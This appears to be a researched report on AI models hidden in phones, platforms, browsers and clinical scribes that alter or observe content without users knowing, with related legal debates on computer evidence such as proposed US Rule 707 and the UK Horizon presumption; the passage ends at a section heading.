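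In January 2026, federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting, and someone used AI to sharpen a frame of the grainy footage. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that the sharpened image showed one agent with no head or hands, and a leg merged with a gun on the ground. The image spread on Instagram, Facebook, X and Threads. Senator Dick Durbin then displayed it in a speech on the Senate floor, as the news agency AFP reported in The Peninsula's *'Misrepresent reality'* (2026).

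The picture reached the Senate even though it had an obvious error, a missing head. People who already know from other videos what happened may look at such a picture for its meaning without examining it closely. The less obvious changes could be more misleading. In this picture, the model had changed the area around a gun, and after a shooting people want to know who held a gun and where it was.

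The picture also harmed the case Durbin wanted to make. The shooting was real and the original footage was available, but anyone who wanted to dismiss the evidence could now truthfully say that the senator had shown an AI-altered image.

The news channel MS NOW also aired a portrait of Pretti that AI had altered to make his shoulders look broader, according to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets* (2026). Critics, including the podcaster Joe Rogan, accused the channel of making him more handsome. MS NOW told the fact-checking site Snopes that it had taken the picture from the internet without realizing that anyone had edited it. If so, the channel did not know that a model had altered the picture, and its viewers had even less information about where the picture came from.

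### Forensic guidance and proposed Rule 707

The main guidance for American video analysts comes from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members come from federal, state and local law enforcement. In *Puloka*, Fredericks testified that the group had warned against using AI enhancement in court. The passage quoted from its guidance is milder, stating that with machine-learning methods "it can be challenging to identify what processes were applied" and to repeat the steps accurately. This objection is about reproducibility and is not a finding that the pictures are wrong. A tool that kept full records and always gave the same output could partly address it.

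According to Casebriefs, the group considers nearest neighbor the most accurate way to enlarge small objects in a picture while preserving detail. The method produces the blockiest results, but it is less likely than others to mislead viewers about how much detail the camera recorded. When an object is only a few pixels wide, it also distorts the object's shape and size less.

Resch reports that SWGDE and a standards body connected to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both call for testing tools before using them in casework. In December 2024, the US Justice Department recommended that developers of AI forensic tools document their training data and that the tools be assessed for demographic bias. Analysts who follow this advice are unlikely to use an untested enhancement model in a case, but neither the Westbrook officer nor Racherbaeumer was a video analyst.

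Federal judges have considered a more general rule. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party who calls an expert must show that the expert's methods are reliable. But it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies when someone presents AI output without an expert, for example through a police officer who ran the program but doesn't know how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same reliability requirements to that output.

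The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the ACLU, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

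In May 2026, the committee decided not to send the rule forward. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

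The committee planned to have outside experts review the draft in the fall and scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

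Even if the draft rule took effect, it might not cover sharpened pictures. It applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A program's conclusion that two faces match clearly qualifies, but the draft does not settle whether a sharpened face does. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the model has in effect given an opinion about what the blurred pixels showed. The other side would reply that it is just a clearer picture.

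### What if nobody says that the picture was enhanced?

The rules described above do little when lawyers do not know that a video was enhanced. The *Frye* hearing in *Puloka* took place because the defense disclosed the use of Topaz. The notice requirement in Rule 707 would have the same limitation, because a prosecutor who gets a sharpened video from a shop owner and believes it came straight from the security camera would not know there was anything to give notice of.

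The committee has also drafted a rule on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), which it is holding in reserve. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. The words "in part" might cover a sharpened face. But the draft applies only to generative AI, and the expert in *Puloka* did not know whether his own tool used it. An opponent with only the finished video would know even less. The committee is asking whether the rule should cover all AI, which would avoid that problem.

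The committee sees no need for the deepfake rule yet, partly because so few judges have encountered the problem. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, only 15 judges reported having dealt with deepfake issues. That was 1.6 percent of the 931 respondents, a total given in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The figure is good evidence that disputes about deepfakes are rare, but judges could report only the cases in which somebody had raised the issue. It is almost no evidence of how often courts see enhanced pictures that nobody questions.

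Lawyers can look for signs of enhancement themselves. Resch mentions waxy skin, glasses that merge into a face, background lines that vanish behind a person and don't reappear, and sharp white teeth where the original had a blurry closed mouth. These signs are worth checking for, but subtle enhancement may leave no visible signs, and better models will presumably leave fewer.

A more reliable approach is to ask for the source recording in every case where a picture matters, whether or not anyone suspects AI. In Westbrook, the original photo settled the argument at once. Resch recommends demanding the original file with its metadata, the name and version of any software used, the settings, and any versions the analyst rejected. Running the same tool again may give a different picture, which would show that at least some of the detail came from the software.

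Courts could make this routine by requiring anyone who offers a picture to hand over the earliest available file and state what they did to it. This would be much less of a burden than having to prove that every video is genuine, which the committee rightly does not want to require. It would not help when the original no longer exists, as may happen with security systems that record over old footage, or when the person offering the picture doesn't know that it was altered before they received it. Some phone cameras also enhance pictures by default, so even the earliest file may not be a plain recording of what reached the lens.

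## Which models inside consumer devices have changed content without telling the owner?

Models in Samsung's phone cameras, Apple's notification summaries and YouTube's video processing have changed content in ways that surprised people. YouTube is the clearest case of a company telling nobody, because it altered creators' videos after upload and explained the changes only when creators complained. Samsung and Apple had usually disclosed something, for example in a setting or in marketing, but not where it would help someone looking at a particular photo or message.

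All these models *alter* content. They take in a photo, video or message and return a changed version. Other hidden models *observe* people, for instance to guess whether a user is a child. When an altering model fails, it produces something false, and anyone who has the original can compare the two. An observing model can misjudge someone, but people may object to it even when it is accurate, because they never agreed to be observed. They also usually see no output to check.

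### From the sensor to the saved photo

Even in a simple digital camera, each pixel on the sensor typically measures only red, green or blue light, and software calculates the other two colors from neighboring pixels. About two-thirds of the color values in an ordinary photo are therefore calculated.

A phone then merges several frames taken in quick succession. Samsung (2023) explains that its phones combine more than ten for a moon shot at 25x zoom or higher. Random noise differs between frames, so merging them partly cancels it out. If the noise in each frame is independent, averaging ten frames reduces it to about a third (1/√10 ≈ 0.32). Laptop Mag's *Samsung refutes 'fake' Moon shot claims* points out that phones also merge frames for night photos.

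The software also adjusts brightness, color and sharpness, which can mislead viewers even when it adds no objects. When Samsung's camera detects the moon in the early evening, it darkens the surrounding sky, so the photo may appear to have been taken later.

Some phones combine different moments into one photo. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* describes a feature that analyzes up to 150 frames of a group photo and, if no single frame is good enough, blends several into one. Each face may be genuine, but the group never looked like that at any one moment. This hardly matters for a birthday photo, but it would matter if someone used it to show who was looking at whom.

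Detail enhancement is the step most likely to add content. One model identifies what is in the picture, and an enhancement model then predicts the detail that the sensor did not record.

### The blurred moon

PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023) describes how, in March 2023, a Reddit user called ibreakphotos blurred a photo of the moon to remove its detail, displayed it on a computer screen and photographed the screen with a Samsung phone. The phone produced a moon with craters. The user argued that merging frames could not explain the craters because every frame showed the same blurred picture.

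Two follow-up tests strengthened the case. The user put two moons side by side, and the phone enhanced only one, according to BGR's *Samsung Accused Of Faking Galaxy S23 Ultra's Amazing Moon Photos*. Ordinary sharpening would have affected both. The user also added a plain gray square to a blurry moon, and the phone gave the square a moonlike texture, according to PetaPixel's *Samsung Explains the Tech Behind its ‘Faked’ Moon Photos* (2023). This test is the most convincing because a plain gray square has no hidden detail for software to recover.

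Journalists at Tom's Guide tried the blurred-moon test and got "a fuzzy mess" (*Samsung responds to fake moon photo accusations*). They suggested that their software version was different, or that Samsung had already switched the processing off. A PhoneArena reviewer got a detailed moon, but only after zooming in further. The effect therefore seems real but dependent on the settings, so an owner who tried the test once at the wrong zoom could easily conclude that the phone added nothing.

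Samsung explained on March 15 that, since the Galaxy S21, its Scene Optimizer feature had been able to recognize the moon and apply a "detail enhancement engine" after merging the frames. Samsung denied placing another image over the photo. The denial is compatible with the tests, since a model that has learned what the moon looks like can draw craters without pasting in a stored picture.

Owners could turn Scene Optimizer off in the camera settings, but they couldn't tell from its name that it draws craters in photos of the moon. The moon is an unusually harmless subject because the same side always faces Earth, so a model that fills in the typical view will often be close to the truth.

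Samsung has promised, including on a support page, to keep improving the feature to reduce confusion between photographing the real moon and an image of it. If Samsung succeeded, the Reddit test would stop working, but the phone could still add detail to photos of the real moon.

### Google's generative zoom

Google has been much more open about the Pixel 10 Pro, which it launched in 2025. Its long zoom uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action* states that the phone uses generative AI to "extrapolate details that the camera sensor couldn't physically capture". According to the Google store page, the phone captures several frames, analyzes the scene and rebuilds the distant image with new pixels. The older zoom, which doesn't use this model, goes up to 30x, and the new one goes up to 100x.

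Buyers of the next phone got a vaguer description. *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) credits the Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom to a new chip and "our latest imaging models", with a footnote that results may vary. Someone who read only that announcement would not learn that the phone invents detail.

The invented detail can be wrong. Android Authority reported that an early 100x photo of a passenger jet showed wings that were far too thin and an engine that was not attached. Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos* compared photos of the moon taken with a Pixel 10 Pro XL and a telescope, and found the phone's craters convincing but "not entirely accurate". The same phone made large words on distant signs much clearer but failed on some smaller ones. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) found that the newer phone still replaces unreadable text with nonsense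 shapes, though these are easier to notice than a sharp but wrong house number.

Google sensibly limits the damage in two ways. It does not apply the diffusion model to people, although this depends on the phone recognizing that a distant blur is a person. The Pixel 10 Pro XL also saves the unenhanced photo alongside the enhanced one. But if the owner sends an insurer only the enhanced version, the insurer has nothing to compare it with.

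### Is all digital photography processed anyway?

Phone makers and some reviewers point out that all digital photos are processed. TechRadar's *Samsung denies that its S23 Ultra Space Zoom moon photos are fake* places all photography on a scale from real to artificial. Google's labels reflect a similar view. The Pixel 10 marks even ordinary photos as "computational capture", according to IPTC, which maintains the labeling standard.

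This defense holds for color calculation and frame merging, and mostly for brightness adjustments. All three can introduce errors, but their results still depend on the light that reached the sensor. The defense does not hold for the gray square, because the phone added a texture that was not in front of the lens.

The argument also leaves out what owners expect. People who choose night mode know that the phone will brighten the scene, and most would be happy with the result. Few people who zoom in on a car expect the phone to make up part of the bumper. A maker could reasonably defend both features, but the zoom feature needs a much clearer warning, especially because many people use phone photos to document damage or deliveries.

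### YouTube's changes to Shorts

YouTube used the same defense in 2025, when creators discovered that it had been altering their Shorts, the platform's short vertical videos. Viewers had noticed clips with strangely neat faces and hair as early as June, according to Tubefilter (2025). The musician Rick Beato thought a clip of his interview with a guitarist looked filtered. In August, Rhett Shull, another musician, with about 750,000 subscribers, published a video about the changes and complained that viewers would mistake the altered clips for AI-generated ones.

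Digital Camera World's *YouTube admits to applying AI processing* reports that Rene Ritchie, YouTube's creator liaison, confirmed that the company was running an experiment on some Shorts to "unblur, denoise, and improve clarity". Ritchie said the experiment used only "traditional machine learning", with no generative AI or upscaling, and compared it to what a modern smartphone does when recording.

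The distinction between AI and machine learning is not very helpful here, because a model that removes blur has to guess the missing detail, whether or not its maker calls it generative. The comparison with smartphones is also weak, as TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* explains. A phone processes the picture before the owner sees it, so the owner can reject the result. YouTube changed creators' videos after they had approved them, and audiences saw the changed versions under the creators' names.

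On August 26, Ritchie announced that YouTube was working on an opt-out, and the company now offers one. According to YouTube's *Video & audio quality enhancements*, the platform may automatically adjust a video's color, sharpness and sound, and raise its resolution. Creators can opt out only on a computer, by unticking a box in the advanced settings. The setting covers future uploads but not videos already on the site. Viewers can switch back to the original resolution. This is an improvement on an unannounced experiment, but creators who never open the settings may still not know that YouTube can alter their videos.

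### False headlines under the BBC's name

Apple's notification summaries changed text rather than images. The feature condenses several alerts into a line or two so the owner doesn't have to read each one. TechSpot reports that on December 13, 2024, two days after the feature launched in the UK, its summary of several BBC headlines claimed that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. Mangione was alive, and police had arrested him for the murder of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive.

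The phone's owner could have known that Apple's software wrote the summaries, but the false claim appeared as BBC news. The BBC had no part in writing it and could not correct it. Silicon UK's *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines* reports that the BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment at the time.

In another case, the feature turned a New York Times headline about an international arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu into "Netanyahu arrested". It reported an order to arrest someone as an arrest, much as AI scribes have recorded plans as if they had already happened. Willison (2024) attributes the summaries to a small language model that runs on the phone. heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* reports that other summaries named a false darts champion and wrongly said that a tennis player had come out.

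Apple replied to the BBC that its AI notification summaries were optional and that it was improving them with user feedback. Feedback is a poor safeguard, because most people who read a plausible summary have no reason to open the article and check. In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software. It also added a notice that the feature was unfinished and could produce unexpected results, according to Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta*.

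News summaries came back later that year with iOS 26. Apple asked owners to switch them on or off separately from other summaries, and warned in red that summarizing "may change the meaning of the original headlines". Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back* quotes the warning from an account of the test version. The warning is direct, but owners see it when they turn the feature on, perhaps months before they read a false headline.

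The summaries can also add details that are harder to notice than a false report of a death. For *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the nonprofit AI Forensics ran test messages through Apple's model. The model invented an association in 15 percent of 900 ambiguous social scenarios, and 72 percent of those associations followed a stereotype. In a separate test of messages about people's jobs, 77 percent of the summaries linked a pronoun to one profession, although the message did not make clear whom the pronoun meant.

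These rates do not apply to everyday messages because, as AppleInsider points out, the researchers deliberately wrote ambiguous texts and ran them through developer tools. Family members who text each other usually know who "she" is. But the owner might well miss this kind of error in a real message.

### An obscene voicemail

A Land Rover garage in Scotland left a customer, Louise Littlejohn, a voicemail inviting her to an event. Her iPhone's transcript of the message contained an insult and a question about sex, BBC News reported in February 2025. Littlejohn could see that a car dealer was unlikely to have said this, and she could still play the recording.

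The phone line, background noise and a Scottish accent probably all made the call harder to transcribe. iPhone owners can see that they are reading a transcript of a voicemail, so the model was less hidden than YouTube's. Apple does not seem to have announced any change in response.

### The model that came with the browser

In 2026, the dispute shifted from what models do to how they get onto people's computers. Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist, found a file of about 4 gigabytes in the folder of Google's Chrome browser that contained Gemini Nano, a small language model. In That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, Hanff reconstructs the installation from the log of file changes kept by Apple's operating system.

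Hanff set up a new browser profile on April 23 for an automated test, and no human typed or clicked anything in it. The next day, Chrome created a folder, unpacked the model and moved it into place, all in 14 minutes and 28 seconds. This is good evidence that the download did not depend on anyone choosing an AI feature.

In Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, a journalist then checked other computers for the file. One Mac had it, and it came back minutes after the journalist deleted its folder. A colleague's laptop didn't have it, and it appeared on a second Mac shortly after a Chrome update. Google replied that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024, partly to detect scams without sending data to its servers. It also said it had begun adding an off switch to the settings in February. Engadget notes that Hanff appears to have missed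 this switch.

By August, Google had explained on its help page that Chrome needs about 20 gigabytes of free space to download the models, which take up only about 4 once installed. Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026) reports that deleting the files by hand does not prevent another download, but the switch does.

Hanff's complaint concerns the model's installation, not any altered text. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* explains that Chrome may use the model to rephrase writing, summarize pages, organize tabs and warn about scams. The model's role is obvious when a user asks it to rephrase a sentence, but to warn about a scam it must first examine what the user is looking at. The same model can therefore both change text and observe what the user views.

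Users can also be wrong about which model they are using. Hanff reports that Chrome's prominent "AI Mode" button sends queries to Google instead of using the model on the computer. Someone who had heard about the local model might reasonably assume their query stays on the computer, and so type something private.

Websites can also use the installed model. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* reports that any site with an encrypted connection can run the model without asking the user or showing that it is active. TrendAI sells security products, so it has an interest in drawing attention to such risks. If its description is right, a site could rewrite its text on the reader's computer, and the reader would assume the publisher had written it.

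### Models that observe people

In February 2024, a vending machine at the University of Waterloo in Canada showed an error message that named a facial-recognition program, and a student posted a photo of the screen on Reddit. Until the program crashed, students buying candy had no obvious reason to think the machine was analyzing their faces.

The machine's supplier replied that the software only detected when a face was present, to wake the purchase screen, and did not store pictures. Detecting a face is much less intrusive than identifying the person. But the manufacturer also advertised estimates of customers' age and gender, and students could not tell from the outside which of these the machine was doing. The university decided to remove the machines.

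Unlike the moon photos, this case involved no false output. The students would have had the same objection even if the software had worked perfectly for years. The error message showed that the program existed, but not what it had done with anyone's face.

Other observing models do make mistakes that affect people directly. In August 2025, YouTube began using AI to guess users' ages and restrict what it showed to users it judged to be minors. An adult misclassified as a minor has to prove their age, for example with government identification or a credit card, according to TechNews' *YouTube becomes latest platform turn on content-limiting feature without notifying users*. YouTube had announced the system publicly, but a user who missed the news could learn about the model only after it classified them as a minor, and could not find the error by comparing two versions of anything.

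People who suspect that a model is observing them may find it hard to establish that it is. In a proposed class action, users accused Google of tracking their private emails, chats and video calls through its Gemini assistant. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the suit because the users had not given enough specifics about what data Google accessed, which Google is much better placed to know than they are. The judge allowed them to amend the suit.

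## How does an error come to light when nobody suspects a model?

When nobody suspects a model, an error usually comes to light because someone happens to notice that a document contradicts itself, an original or their own memory. Even then, people often correct the one document without finding the cause. Before anyone can fix the model, four conditions must hold:

1. Someone looks at the passage that contains the error.
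2. A source recording, or a memory of the event, remains to compare it with.
3. The person recognizes the mismatch as an error.
4. A report reaches someone who can trace the error to the model.

An example with invented probabilities shows how quickly the chance falls. Suppose someone reads the wrong passage in half of all cases, and a recording or a clear memory remains in 40 percent of those. Suppose also that readers who have something to compare it with recognize half of the errors, and that one recognized error in ten leads to a report that reaches the right person:

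0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01

If people noticed 100 out of 1,000 errors and reported 10 of them to the developer, the developer might honestly believe that the product rarely made mistakes. If people reported half of the errors they noticed, the developer would hear about 50, without anyone reading more carefully.

A recurring fault is more likely to come to light than a single error. If each error had an independent 1 percent chance of reaching the developer, the chance that at least one of 300 did so would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. But the chances are not independent. If support staff dismiss the first report because they have never heard of the problem, they will probably dismiss the next one for the same reason.

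### The scanners that changed numbers

A fault in Xerox office scanners that went unnoticed for years is one example, although it did not involve a modern AI model. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the German computer scientist Kriesel describes how it surfaced on July 24, 2013, when he was looking at a construction plan scanned on a Xerox WorkCentre. The plan gave each room's floor area in a small box. In the scan, one room was marked as about 22 square meters and a much larger room next to it as 14.

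The wrong numbers were sharp and neatly placed, like those an enhancement model produces when it guesses a number plate wrong. Kriesel had switched off text recognition, so the machine was changing the image itself, not misreading characters and retyping them.

The cause was file compression. The software cut the page into small pieces, such as single characters, and grouped the pieces that looked alike. It stored one piece from each group and used it in place of the others. When the matching was too loose, a 6 could be grouped with an 8, and the scan then showed an 8 in both places. The software matched patterns by comparing shapes on the page and did not predict what belonged there. The file format, JBIG2, also allows a safer method that stores the differences between each piece and its replacement, but Xerox seems not to have used it.

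Kriesel also found a table of costs, scanned several weeks earlier, in which a 65 had become an 85. That error stood out because the numbers in such tables normally run in ascending order. In both documents, something else on the page contradicted the wrong number. There might be nothing on the page to contradict a changed dose on a prescription or a changed total on an invoice.

Scanning a page twice and comparing the results would not have reliably revealed errors. The WorkCentre 7556 made different errors on each of three runs, so a comparison would have revealed them, just as repeated runs revealed sentences that Whisper had invented. But the WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors every time, so a comparison would have missed them.

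Kriesel told Xerox the next day. The telephone support staff and the technicians who visited had not known that the machines could swap characters, though some of them reproduced the fault on their own devices. After a week without a solution, he published his findings. Readers around the world then reproduced the fault, and one found a small notice about character substitution in the machine's settings menu.

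On August 6, Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice president, confirmed to Kriesel that the company knew about the substitutions. They were an accepted effect of a compression setting called "normal", and the 300-page manuals mentioned them twice. Some people at Xerox could have explained the wrong numbers at once, but the staff who took customers' reports did not know that the setting caused them.

Xerox at first said the machines were safe at their factory settings. A correction in HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* reports the company's claim that the error occurred only if users changed two settings. Within days, Kriesel produced wrong numbers using the compression setting Xerox recommended and a higher resolution than it had called for. On August 12, the company confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could change numbers at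 every compression setting.

Most of this comes from Kriesel's own account, but Xerox did not dispute his part. A company statement quoted in Page2Pixel's *When copiers aren't copying as they should…* (2013) credits him with uncovering the problem and thanks him. The first patches came out on August 22 and removed the pattern matching. But Xerox had no central list of customers, so nobody could tell how many of the hundreds of thousands of affected machines were patched. In March 2015, Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archiving.

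Over eight years, other people must have found wrong numbers in their scans, and presumably most of them blamed whoever had typed the original. Those who discovered the cause had reasons to keep quiet about it. Companies that asked Kriesel for help did not want publicity, and some large ones did not even want their own employees to know.

### Errors that patients found

Errors can also surface when they affect someone with the knowledge and standing to complain. The BBC knew what its headlines said and could complain to Apple about a false one. By contrast, the face-analysis software in the Waterloo vending machine became known only because it crashed. Patients are often well placed to spot a mistake in an AI-written note, since they remember the appointment and have a strong interest in an accurate record, but they find it much harder to get anyone to trace the cause.

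Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports several cases in which a patient noticed an error that a health professional had missed. Stanciuc describes some of the errors the group collected. In one, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning the test had found no demyelination, a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The AI scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. Another scribe recorded the wrong drug, one with a similar name. A third wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

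A patient who has never taken Prozac can see without medical training that the note is wrong. The missing "null" is much harder to catch, because a patient who hasn't seen the test result has nothing to compare the note with. Omissions are also hard to spot. For example, one summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

Stanciuc calls the patient the person least equipped to know what the note should have said. That is fair for a test result, but patients are usually the best source on things like which drugs they take or what they told the doctor.

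Rebecca Green, a patient in Australia, found an error when she read a letter that her urologist had sent to her family doctor. She had earlier agreed to let the urologist use an AI scribe. Gefen (2026) reports in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* that the letter described her as taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. Green had never taken them. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time and feared that a record of illegal drug use could affect her case.

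The urologist apologized and corrected the letter, but could not work out how the mushrooms got into it. It seemed to be a mistake in dictation or transcription. The correction protected Green. But if the scribe was at fault, it could make the same kind of mistake with another patient, and its developer would have learned nothing useful from the corrected letter.

Another patient, a health professional, told Healthwatch England about finding a misdiagnosis in an AI-written summary. Staff eventually corrected it but called it a typo. If the clinic recorded it as one, a search of its files for AI errors would miss it. Many patients would not have known to suspect AI. Of the 2,795 people in Healthwatch England's poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90 percent were not aware that an AI scribe was used. Many of those appointments probably did not involve one, but patients who don't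 know about a scribe are likely to blame the doctor for its errors.

Recognizing an error does not always resolve it. A patient with a communication disability read AI-generated notes in the National Health Service's app and found that they did not match what the patient remembered or had meant to say. The patient felt that the practice's doctors were unwilling to accommodate the disability. Without a recording, a patient in such a dispute has only memory to set against an official record.

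These cases show that patients catch some errors that clinicians miss, but not how often. Healthwatch England received 44 stories through a voluntary survey. People who had found a mistake had more reason to respond, and patients could not report errors they never noticed.

### Should clinics keep the recording?

A recording could have shown whether anyone mentioned mushrooms in Green's appointment. Without the audio, the patient may be the only person who remembers what was said, because the doctor will have seen many other patients.

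The company Nabla built an AI scribe on OpenAI's Whisper. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that the scribe erased the original audio for what Nabla's chief technology officer called "data safety reasons". By then, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million medical visits.

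Nabla knew that Whisper could hallucinate and said it was addressing the problem. It also required clinicians to edit and approve each note. But nobody could check an old transcript against what people had said. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters that taking away the ground truth makes it impossible to catch errors.

Losing the audio matters most when somebody discovers a fault later. Suppose a developer learned that one version of its model sometimes inserted drug names during long pauses. A clinic that still had the audio could run the affected visits through a corrected model and look for differences, but a clinic without it would know only that some of its notes were wrong, not which ones. Offices that had thrown away their paper originals after scanning them on a faulty Xerox machine had the same problem.

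The case for deletion is also strong. A recorded consultation can contain a patient's voice, sexual history and family troubles, and usually holds far more than the note. Anyone who stole the audio, or obtained it through a court, would get all of it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California lawmaker, refused to sign a form that would have let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with companies including Microsoft. She objected to for-profit companies having access to such intimate conversations.

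Keeping recordings could make medical records less accurate if it discouraged patients from speaking openly, because a recording cannot show what a patient chose not to mention, such as abuse. In Healthwatch England's poll, 48 percent were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 28 percent were when discussing mental health and 23 percent when discussing domestic abuse. The question was about scribes in general, not stored audio, but people who dislike being transcribed are unlikely to be happier about a permanent recording.

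A reasonable compromise is for the clinic, not the vendor, to keep the audio until the patient has had a few weeks to read the note. This would cover the errors patients are most likely to notice, such as a drug they have never taken, but it would not help a doctor who comes across a doubtful allergy years later. The clinic could keep the transcript for longer, since it is less revealing than a recording, but the transcript would include any mistakes the speech-to-text model made.

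### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain's Horizon scandal, people immediately noticed the errors and complained about them, but the errors took two decades to come fully to light. Horizon was accounting software, not an AI model, that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. It reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office accused the subpostmasters, who ran the branches, of taking the money. According to Elkington's *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*, courts convicted over 900 people of theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon data.

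A change in the law of England and Wales made these prosecutions easier. Under section 69 of a 1984 act, anyone relying on a computer-produced document had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that Parliament repealed this section in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

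The Post Office had supported the change. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage* quotes Post Office legal staff describing the old rule as "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Before Horizon, an average of six subpostmasters or staff were convicted each year, while Elkington's figure works out at more than 50 a year. That increase should have raised doubts about the new software, but an organization that trusted Horizon could see it as proof that the software was finally catching thieves.

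Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for overturning the presumption as low in principle, and once a defendant meets it, the prosecution has to prove that the system was reliable. But most evidence of a software fault is inside the system, which the defendant does not control. Defendants may need the system's records to raise a doubt, and a court may be reluctant to order the release of those records until someone has raised one.

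The subpostmasters had read the accounts and knew they had not taken the money. But they lacked the technical records that could have shown where the shortfall came from, and they were reporting the problem to the same organization that was prosecuting them. Each conviction made the next subpostmaster's complaint less believable. Computer Weekly reports that, in a High Court case that ended in December 2019, a group of subpostmasters proved that computer errors had caused shortfalls.

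It is harder to say how much of this was due to the presumption. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, written by university researchers for Bentham's Gaze, states that the Post Office relied on it. But in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a journalist reports knowing of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted it. Both could be right, because a presumption can apply without anyone mentioning it. The prosecution doesn't offer proof that the computer worked, and nobody asks for it. Even with the presumption in place, though, the Post Office might have prevented many of the convictions by properly disclosing what it knew about Horizon's faults.

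### Where reform of the presumption stands

The government took evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed bringing back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records her argument that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases. She withdrew the proposal after the debate.

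Computer evidence is now part of many prosecutions, including large numbers of driving cases, and bringing back the old requirement to prove every system reliable could slow them all down. The old certificates were also sometimes weak evidence that a system was reliable. An expert witness who commented on Post Office Scandal recalled a case in which a store detective had vouched for the computer.

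Chakrabarti returned in March with a more practical version. It would have abolished the presumption but still allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that France, Germany and India were already stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts had kept working.

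The minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Chakrabarti accepted this and withdrew her amendment on March 10. The bill became the *Victims and Courts Act 2026*, which the UK Parliament published on May 8. New procedural rules could make it easier to challenge a computer's output, but Arbuthnot pointed out in the debate that they would leave the presumption in place.

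Baroness Kidron asked during the debate, according to Westminster Brief, how someone can contest a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Any new rules will have to answer that question. Chakrabarti's amendment would have admitted any computer evidence that nobody challenged, so, like the American rules on enhanced video, it would have done little to help a defendant who did not know a model was involved.

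The government's proposed reform could also leave out some evidence that hidden models have altered. In its call for evidence, the government wanted the reform to cover material generated by software, including AI, but not material that a device merely captures, such as digital photographs and video. A phone photo in which a model has filled in missing detail falls into both categories.

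## Do the people who sign off on the output catch its errors?

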